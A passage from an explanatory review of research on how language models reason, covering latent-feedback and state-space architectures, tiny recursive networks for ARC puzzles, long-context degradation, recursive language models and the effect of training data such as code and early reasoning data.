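| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
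| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

The two middle columns show the same model, so the difference between them is due to feedback during use. Feedback raised the school maths score by about three points and changed the other scores by less than one point, in either direction. Running the prompt through the model a second time raised the MATH-500 score to 48.4, and a version with 50% more training computation reached 49.0 without that second run.

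The paper's most suggestive result is that, before instruction tuning and without worked examples in the prompt, the model often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems when feedback was on, with no loss of accuracy. This would make sense if the vector held intermediate results that the model otherwise had to write down. The effect was "less pronounced" after instruction tuning, according to the paper, though Raschka writes that it disappears. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the tuning examples came from ordinary models that write out every step, but they haven't tested this. Raschka also points out that they didn't check whether a larger ordinary model would write shorter solutions too.

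*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy in larger models, retraining the Full-Bandwidth Transformer at three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, alongside a new rival design. At the smallest size, the Full-Bandwidth Transformer's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 1.18 times as much text. But the second run over the last quarter of training takes about 25% more computation, so in this test the feedback added more computation than it saved.

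Xiong and colleagues' own design did better. They had noticed that the top layer isn't the best source of feedback, perhaps because it specialises in predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. In their version, every layer can use the outputs of all the layers at or above its own level at the previous position. This improved the model as much as training it on 1.38 times as much text. But they concede that a larger ordinary model using the same extra computation would have done about as well.

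That is close to the conclusion about looping, and the pattern of gains is similar. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the new kind of feedback added 3.1 points on two sets of maths word problems and 0.8 on knowledge questions. Unlike looping, feedback adds only about 1% more computation per token when the model is in use. A company that trains a model once and serves it to millions of people might accept the more expensive training.

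A developer might also worry about being unable to read some of the model's reasoning. Looping twice at most doubles the number of steps between one readable token and the next. Feedback lets a computation continue from token to token without passing through a word, so the longest hidden chain grows with the length of the text. Wang's group lists this as a limitation and suggests that developers could train classifiers to monitor the vectors.

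### A fixed-size memory

Feedback adds a running vector to a transformer that still stores keys and values for every earlier token. State-space and linear-attention layers drop that store. They keep a state of fixed size and overwrite it at each token:

new state = A × old state + what the token adds

The matrix A depends on the token, so the layer can selectively keep or discard information. This saves memory on long texts. At first sight it also looks ideal for the cup game, because the layer could keep five numbers, a 1 for the cup with the ball and a 0 for each of the others, and update them at every swap.

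Early versions such as Mamba can't do this because their A is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. That can shrink a number or leave it unchanged, but swapping cups 1 and 2 requires the first two numbers to trade places. The added term can't help either, because it depends on the token, which doesn't reveal where the ball is. Stacking a fixed number of these layers still gives a model that can solve only problems in TC0, the same class that limits ordinary transformers.

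The factors in these early versions also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out an even simpler task, remembering whether a light is on after a series of flicks of the switch. A layer can do this by flipping the sign of one number at each flick, but that takes a factor of −1. Swaps also need a factor of −1. Exchanging two numbers reverses the sign of their difference, so any matrix that performs a swap has −1 as one of its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches or flips particular directions).

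Both problems have one solution. The DeltaNet family of layers uses

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that the layer computes from the token, and β is a number. With β between 0 and 1, the layer erases some or all of what it stored in the direction k. If β may go up to 2, the layer can also flip that direction. Take k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and β = 2, and A exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the other three alone, which is exactly a swap. One layer can then follow 64 swaps, or 64,000. If each token stands for an arbitrary rearrangement of the five cups, the layer may need four such matrices per token, because four swaps are enough to produce any rearrangement.

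These layers can train in parallel without the approximation that the Full-Bandwidth Transformer needs. Their updates are matrices, so a processor can combine them in pairs, as in the quick method for the cup game.

Like the constructions for deep transformers, this shows that a solution exists, but not that training will find it. A fixed-size state can also hold only a limited amount of information, such as the position of a ball but not a whole phone book. Wang and colleagues note that developers in practice combine Mamba or DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, which makes up for what the simpler updates can't represent. It is therefore hard to tell how much the recurrent layers contribute to a hybrid model's reasoning score unless the developers also train a full-attention model on the same text. A hybrid that writes out its reasoning also may not need this kind of internal tracking.

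### Tiny networks for grid puzzles

In June 2025, results from a very small network seemed to show that architecture could matter more than scale. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and no language training, and its developers reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of the ARC-AGI puzzles, after training on only 1,000 tasks. Each puzzle illustrates its rule with a few pairs of coloured grids. HRM's brain-inspired design has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds the result back in several times so that the network can improve its answer.

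The paper drew millions of views on social media, and the competition's organisers decided to check it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a test on hidden puzzles and a series of ablations, in which the testers removed or replaced one part at a time. samot-gc's summary of the results, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, gives the scores as 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. That is still impressive for such a small network.

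The hierarchy contributed little to the score, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place. The outer loop made a big difference, especially during training. Creating altered copies of each puzzle before training also made a big difference, though 300 copies were enough and the paper had used 1,000. Most of the score came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles themselves, and training on other puzzles helped only a little.

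The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, fits this diagnosis. Its single network, with about 7 million parameters, repeatedly revises a draft answer and a separate working vector. According to ARC Prize, which gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards, TRM scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It did better than the hierarchical model it succeeded, with no hierarchy and about a quarter of the parameters.

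*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the released model's score depended on more than recursion. Voting over 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points. The network also receives a label that identifies the puzzle, and accuracy fell to zero when the experimenters replaced this label with a blank or random one. The network evidently can't work out the rule from the puzzle's grids alone. It learns the rule during training and uses the label to retrieve it. ARC Prize describes such networks as programs for solving particular tasks, written in weights instead of code. CompressARC, another prize-winner, goes further by training a new network on each puzzle alone, and it scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1.

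This is why the results don't carry over to language models. A chatbot has to answer new questions without changing its weights, whereas these networks need a round of training for every new set of puzzles. They also depend on features of the grids. Rotating a puzzle or changing its colours gives another valid puzzle with a known answer, but there is no equally easy way to create variants of a legal question or a proof. Each answer is also a small grid that the network can revise as a whole. With only 7 million parameters, the networks have almost no room for the facts and vocabulary that ordinary questions require.

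### What the designs have in common

All of these designs carry a vector from one step of computation to the next, so a long calculation doesn't have to be written out in words. This is a sensible response to the limits of a single forward pass, and the vectors do contribute to the calculation when a task consists of dependent steps, as in school maths. But *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) observes that such methods often change both the hidden computation and the amount of computation, and most of them also change the training. Coconut's success on graph puzzles came from its staged curriculum, HRM's came from repeated refinement and practice on the test puzzles, and LOTUS matched written reasoning only when written solutions supplied a target for every vector. In each case, much of the improvement first credited to the architecture came from the training data.

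## Does a longer context window improve reasoning?

The designs in the previous section let a model reason without writing, but most models still write out their reasoning. This text shares the context window with the question and any documents or search results that come with it. A longer window can therefore leave more room for the model's reasoning and let it work with more material. These two possible benefits need separate evidence, because a model that writes 50,000 useful tokens of reasoning may still make poor use of a 50,000-token report.

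### Long solutions and small errors

Room for a long solution only helps if the model gets nearly every step right. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and the model never repairs one. Then t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they succeed 90% of the time. Rearranging gives the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

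steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the longest reliable solution ten times as long. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while models still get much better at long tasks.

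To test this, the group designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of its five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

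Earlier errors also made later ones more likely. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, and Sinha's group separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the model's previous answers. When all the previous totals were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. In models with over 200 billion parameters, length had little effect, but earlier mistakes still lowered accuracy. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another one.

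Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to imitate the text so far. It probably also helps that the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models that answer directly, so a shorter context was better in this case.

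Written reasoning also let models do many additions in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) could do no more than six. Additions can run in parallel, so the limits on a single forward pass don't explain that ceiling. The table shows how many additions the leading reasoning models of 2025 could do with at least 80% success. The last column gives the implied accuracy per step, calculated with the formula above.

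| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but GPT-5 completes runs 18 times as long. Window size can't explain this ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts about a million tokens and GPT-5 only 272,000. At ten tokens per addition, GPT-5's longest run would take about 22,000 tokens, so both models made a mistake long before they filled their windows.

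Models have since become much better at long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the figure is 320 minutes. But most of these tasks involve software, and the models can run their programs and correct their errors, so the formula above no longer applies.

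### Does long-context ability help with short problems?

Adapting a model to long text might also improve its reasoning, even on problems only a few lines long. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by adapting copies of the same model to different context lengths and then fine-tuning each copy on the same worked solutions.

They relied on how most recent models represent position. Attention rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so the match between the two depends on how far apart they are. A constant called theta sets the speed of the rotations. Raising theta slows them, so tokens that are far apart get angles that occurred at shorter distances during training. The group used the term "long-context training" in the paper, but they didn't train on any long documents in this step. They only changed theta or, in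 some tests, blended the model's parameters with those of a model that had a longer window.

The table gives results for Llama 3-8B, which has an 8,000-token window. The retrieval score measures how well the model finds a sentence hidden in 32,000 tokens of other text. The last column averages the results of two rounds of fine-tuning, one on solutions of up to 8,000 tokens and one on solutions of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

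| Theta multiplied by | Retrieval score | MATH-500 before fine-tuning | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20.4% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 77.1 | 17.3% | 59.4% |
| 64 | 35.0 | 14.2% | 57.8% |

A larger theta made the model worse at maths before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the copy with the best retrieval was also the best at maths. The same happened with MMLU-STEM, a set of short multiple-choice science questions, where the score after fine-tuning rose from 71.1% with the original theta to 74.3% with 16 times that value. Yang and colleagues conclude that long-context ability is a foundation for general reasoning.

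A simpler explanation is that the solutions are long, even though the problems are short. After fine-tuning, the unmodified model wrote about 12,000 tokens per MATH-500 problem but could effectively use only about 9,000. The copy with 16 times the theta wrote about 9,000 and could use 32,000. So the experiment mostly shows that a model benefits from having room for its own reasoning steps. This may not explain everything, because four times the theta already gave an effective length of 21,000 tokens, and raising it to 16 times still added 2.4 points.

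The largest gain fits the simpler explanation too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a window of 4,000 tokens, and extending it before fine-tuning raised the model's score on three years of AIME problems from 15% to 28%. Many of the solutions it trained on were longer than the original window. Extending the window beyond the length of the solutions didn't help. A version of Qwen2.5-7B built for a million tokens did worse after fine-tuning than blends of it with the ordinary version.

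### The same problem in a longer text

Long-context tests usually require a model to find a fact hidden in a long document. When a model fails at a harder task, researchers tend to assume that it didn't find the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finding the passage is enough for the model to succeed.

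Researchers took short problems that models can normally solve and split each into the information and the question. They put the information at the start of the prompt, where it is easiest to find, and the question at the end, with essays by the investor Paul Graham in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both parts and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions from MMLU perfectly, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

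Much of the loss occurred when the input was far shorter than the context window. In one task, the model receives the values of 50 variables and must find the sum of three. With about 7,000 tokens of input in a window of 128,000, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du's group replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, by 48 points for Llama on the sums. They then hid the filler from attention altogether, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version. Only the distance between the two was different. These are the results with 30,000 hidden tokens:

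| Task | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

The paper concludes that the length of the input is enough to harm a model. But hiding the filler still leaves the information far from the question, and such distances are rare in training. Another test put the blanks before the information, so that the question followed it immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 20 points. The distance was normal in that test, but the model could attend to thousands of blanks. Both distance and visible filler seem to do harm, and better training on long texts might reduce either effect. Looping helped more on long documents in the *SMELT* experiments, so architecture may matter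 too.

Du and colleagues report accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models. The three commercial models, which they tested with blanks, mostly lost less. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. The exception was a Claude model, which fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. The group didn't measure recitation in the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the evidence for "perfect retrieval" comes from the two small open models.

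The results suggest a simple but partial fix, in which the model first recites the relevant information and then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the recitation. With 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, still below the 76.2% that the same method gave without filler. On a standard test of questions about documents, the method raised GPT-4o's score by at most 4 points. It also works only when the model can tell which passages matter, which is the difficult part of many real tasks.

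In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber studied that difficulty in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They work at Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications and so benefits if customers distrust long prompts. Still, their tests are simple and they published the code. In one test, the models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. They usually found it in a short text but did worse in longer ones, and accuracy fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding one similar sentence, such as one about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

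### How much of this remains in 2026?

Most of these percentages describe models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer models do better on some long texts. The OOLONG test requires a model to classify almost every line of a long list and count the results, so finding one passage isn't enough. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 44% on lists of 131,000 tokens. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports 86.6% for the open model Kimi K2, but on only 20 questions and lists of at most 65,000 tokens.

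Long reasoning is still difficult for some strong models. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of LongCoT-mini, a 2026 set of problems with many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 was the best model in the benchmark's original paper. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains in the newest systems.

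*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of failure in four open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5. Each model had up to 100 turns to answer a hard question by running searches or opening web pages. Everything it found and wrote stayed in its context window of 200,000 tokens or more. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent web searches, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its attempts this way. Telling it to keep searching reduced that share only to 57.8%.

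Hard questions lead to long searches, so a link between length and failure doesn't prove that length causes the failure. But the models also gave up on questions they answered correctly in most other attempts. Among searches of similar length, they gave up more often when more of the steps so far had failed. This resembles what Sinha's group found with wrong sums, and suggests that the contents of the window matter as well as its length.

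### The cost of a million tokens

Longer windows are also expensive. Ordinary attention needs a cache of this size:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1-8B caches a key and a value for each token in the context. It has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. The cache therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens would take 131 gigabytes, about eight times as much as the model's parameters and more than fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Groups of four query heads already share each key-value head, and without this sharing the cache would take 524 gigabytes. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state would reduce the 131 gigabytes to roughly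 a quarter.

Computation also grows with context length. By the rule of thumb from the first section, this model's parameters require about 16 billion operations per token. Comparing one token with a million earlier ones and adding up their values takes about 520 billion more. A token at the end of a million-token text therefore takes more than 30 times as much computation as one at the beginning, so a fair test of a long window has to compare it with other uses of the same computation.

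### Summaries and helpers

The usual alternative to a larger window is to have the model summarise the text so far and continue from the summary. This works when the model doesn't need the details that the summary leaves out. Xia and colleagues found that summarising also helps when the window still has plenty of room, because it removes the record of failed attempts. They compared summarising with deleting old search results, and with having the main model delegate tasks to helpers that work in their own windows and return only a summary. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp.

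| What stays in the window | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer | Searches and other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Summary after 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Search results from the last three turns, with summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| Main task, with helpers' reports | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

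All three methods improved accuracy, but they also made the model search more than twice as much. Many attempts in which the model would have given up now ended without an answer, mostly because it reached the 100-turn limit. To separate the benefit of a cleaner window from the benefit of more searching, the group ran the ordinary method several times on each question, discarded attempts that ended in doubt, and took a majority vote. With the same number of tool calls, the best window-management method still did better than this vote on BrowseComp. On another set of questions, where the models rarely gave up, repeated attempts did as well or better.

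Delegating to helpers worked best for Qwen3.5 but was among the worst methods for GLM-4.7, a slightly weaker model, which did better by deleting or summarizing context. To use helpers well, a model has to know what to delegate. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that managing the context window may also matter in the strongest systems.

### Reading by program

Recursive language models keep the long text outside the context window. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and, if necessary, send each piece to another copy of itself or to a cheaper model. Only a short excerpt of what the code prints goes into the window. The model can repeat this several times before it stores an answer in a designated variable,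 which the software returns.

A program can call a model on every line of a text, or on every pair of lines, without the main model writing out each request. This matters for OOLONG-Pairs, a variant of OOLONG in which the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries. The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens |
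|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the window | 44.0 | 0.1 | Does not fit |
| Summaries | 46.0 | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Program, no calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Program with calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |

A larger window would not have helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the text already takes up only a small fraction of the context window. The program also costs less than reading everything on BrowseComp-Plus, which supplies 1,000 documents with each question, because it can ignore most of them. It cost an average of $0.99 per question, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG, where the model can't skip much, the program cost $0.43, compared with $0.14 for reading the text directly.

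The recursion may not matter much. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, got 94% on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5 when the documents were in a file. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reran the method in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), and GPT-5 did better without calls to other models on two of three tests. On OOLONG, the calls raised its score by only 2.5 points, compared with 20 in the original study, though that test had only 50 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance. They also found that recursion often did worse than direct reading when the text fitted in the context window.

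Alizadeh's group ran eight programs for each question and chose among them by agreement, stated confidence and length, which improved the results by up to 22 points. They matched running time but not computation, so some of that gain comes from the extra attempts.

Wang's small replication also suggests that using a program can hurt performance where direct reading works. On OOLONG, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% to 60.0% when it had to use a program. DeepSeek v3.2 found a hidden number in every text by reading directly, in 3.6 seconds on average. With a program, it took 89.3 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. When copies of the model could start programs of their own, it took 344.5 seconds and succeeded 70% of the time. DeepSeek scored 42.1% on OOLONG with a program and 0% without one, but the 0% was due to the model putting the answers it found in the wrong format. Wang ran each test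 once with 20 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Programs can also do some of the reasoning. With a program, GPT-5.2's score on LongCoT-mini rose from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 37% to 93%, but its maths score fell from 26% to 6%, perhaps because code can follow the rules of chess exactly, while the maths problems are harder to split up. With both a program and hints on how to divide the problems, the model scored higher in every subject than it did without a program. Written reasoning can be divided in the same way. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate context for a subproblem and passes back only the answer, so the window has to hold only the current step rather than the whole solution.

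### Storing the text in the weights

A model can also process a long text by training on it while in use. After reading each passage, it adjusts some of its parameters to predict that passage better, then deletes the passage's keys and values so that memory use doesn't grow with the text's length.

The DeltaNet layers from the previous section already do a small version of this. Suppose the state S is a table of weights that should return the value v when the layer looks up the key k. The error is ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², and one step of ordinary training with step size β changes the table to

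new S = (I − β k kᵀ) × old S + β k vᵀ

The bracketed term is the matrix A from that section. Methods that update weights during use extend this idea to larger networks, which can store more than a single table.

By the same rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it, not counting attention. Updating the weights should therefore be worth the extra computation when a user asks many questions about the same long text, such as a company's code, because the model trains on the text once and doesn't need it in its window afterwards. Updating the weights can also help with an unfamiliar skill, as it did for the small networks that solve ARC puzzles.

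For a single question about a long contract, putting the contract in the context window is better than training the model on it. The cache keeps a separate record of every token, so attention can recover the exact wording of one clause, whereas training mixes each passage into weights that also store everything else. With training, a company would also have to keep a separate set of changed weights for each customer and make sure that training on one customer's documents didn't damage the model's other abilities.

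## Which training data improve reasoning?

Pretraining also stores text in a model's weights, but it uses trillions of tokens, from which the model learns methods as well as facts. Developers choose the text for every phase of training, so they want to know which documents help a model reason, when to train on them, and how much further the later phases can improve its reasoning.

### Tracing answers back to documents

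To find out whether a document mattered for an answer, researchers could remove it, repeat the pretraining and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's error on the document, f is the log-probability the model gives the answer, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. H is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if the document had slightly more weight in training. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

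Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half of the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the rest required a short calculation, such as doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

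The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). The answers to calculations almost never did, even when they were somewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, although the numbers were different, while each factual question had mostly its own set of documents. Many of the top documents for slope problems gave a formula or program for calculating a slope. The group concludes that the models had learned a procedure from such texts and applied it to new numbers. If so, developers don't need to cover every possible problem in the training data, as long as the data show the methods.

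The estimates rely on heavy approximations, such as ignoring the attention parameters. To check the estimates, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples. But they chose kinds of calculation that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about problems at the limit of a model's ability.

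Later experiments changed the training data instead of tracing it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract sequences generated by simple procedures improves later training on ordinary text, code or mathematics. These sequences can't supply facts, so any benefit must come from something else. The initial training might only bring the random starting parameters to a better size. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) raises this possibility, but also finds that particular procedures help with particular skills, which a general change in the size of the parameters wouldn't explain.

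### The dispute over code

Ruis's group found that code, which consists of procedures written out in full, was far more common among the most influential documents than in the training data as a whole. This was true both of the documents that most helped the calculations and of those that most harmed them.

Code usually makes up 10% to 30% of pretraining data, partly because developers believe it improves general reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that support this belief. Ma and colleagues found that mixing code with text improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall results with about 25% code, although performance on knowledge tasks fell sharply when code exceeded 75%.

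Zhao's group suspects that these studies defined code too broadly. Aryabumi's group, for example, included Markdown and web page files, which contain a lot of ordinary prose. Zhao's group therefore divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven parts, separating standalone programs, stripped of comments and explanations, from mixtures of code and prose. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixtures in both cases. When they left the programs out, they replaced them with more of all the other data.

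Models trained without pure code were, as expected, much worse at programming, but they were somewhat better at maths. In the main comparison, pure code lowered maths scores by 14.38% on average and by 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard competition problems. These seem to be relative changes, which look large when scores are low. The paper also gives scores for four smaller models. Each cell shows the score with pure code, then without it.

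| Model | Average in maths | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 → 25.1 | 22.8 → 25.6 | 4.2 → 0.6 |
| Ordinary, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 → 46.6 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 15.6 → 12.9 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 31.6 → 32.9 | 24.0 → 27.0 | 14.2 → 10.8 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 36.2 → 38.5 | 26.4 → 33.6 | 10.2 → 9.3 |

Removing code raised every model's average and MATH-500 score but lowered every OlympiadBench score, the reverse of the main result. The evidence that pure code harms the hardest maths is therefore weak. The experiment does support the more modest claim that pure code does not generally improve reasoning when it replaces other text. The models were also trained on only a small part of the corpus, about 200 billion tokens according to the listed settings if each training sequence had 4,096 tokens, so a longer run might give different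 results.

Zhao and colleagues credit the gains in earlier studies to structured reasoning, meaning text on any subject that sets out subgoals, intermediate steps and checks. To find such text, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from prose, applied it to their maths data and selected the passages it classified as code. They replaced part of the maths data with these passages, keeping the total amount of maths the same. Maths scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%. However, scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 6.29%, perhaps because models learn to solve easy problems better from plain prose.

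But the selected passages were also about five times as long as the original ones and had more derivation steps, so the improvement may come from the added detail rather than the code-like structure. Zhao's group never removed the mixtures of code and prose, so they haven't directly tested whether those mixtures explain the earlier results.

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a result that favours code. The researchers trained small models on a collection of datasets, leaving out one at a time. Without StarCoder, a large dataset of code, the models were worse at predicting both mathematical text and code. StarCoder probably still includes the comments and explanations that the other group removed, so the two results may be compatible. This experiment measured loss, and a model that predicts mathematical text better won't necessarily solve more problems. When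 the researchers fine-tuned a model on code as well as maths, its MATH score rose only from 57.4% to 58.4%, and its GSM8K score fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

### Early or late?

Developers traditionally teach reasoning at the end of training, by fine-tuning a general model on worked solutions. Allen-Zhu's experiments with birth years suggested that some kinds of reasoning should be taught much earlier. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at NVIDIA by training four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each.

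The first model was trained only on general text, which included some maths and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers replaced 20% of the tokens. One got 1.2 million carefully selected examples with long solutions, another got a much larger and more varied dataset of 336 billion tokens, and the last got a combination of both. All four then had the same fine-tuning on the carefully selected examples. Each score is an average over several tests. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

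| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small and carefully selected | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large and varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either. After it, the model with no early reasoning data scored 37.9 and the model with both kinds scored 56.7, a lead of about 19 points. On the 2024 AIME exam, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%.

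Akter's group also gave the first model twice as much fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its score rose to 34.0, still below the weakest of the models with early reasoning data. (The paper puts this gain at 7.4 points, but it seems to start from an average over several fine-tuning datasets. NVIDIA's summary of the paper gives 4.1 points, which matches the table here.)

The experiment shows that early reasoning data help, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The early data made up 20% of a trillion tokens, or 200 billion. The fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of at most 32,000 tokens each, so doubling it could add at most about 154 billion tokens and probably added far fewer. The model that started late was therefore trained on less reasoning data in total. A stricter test would give both models the same number of reasoning tokens at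 different times.

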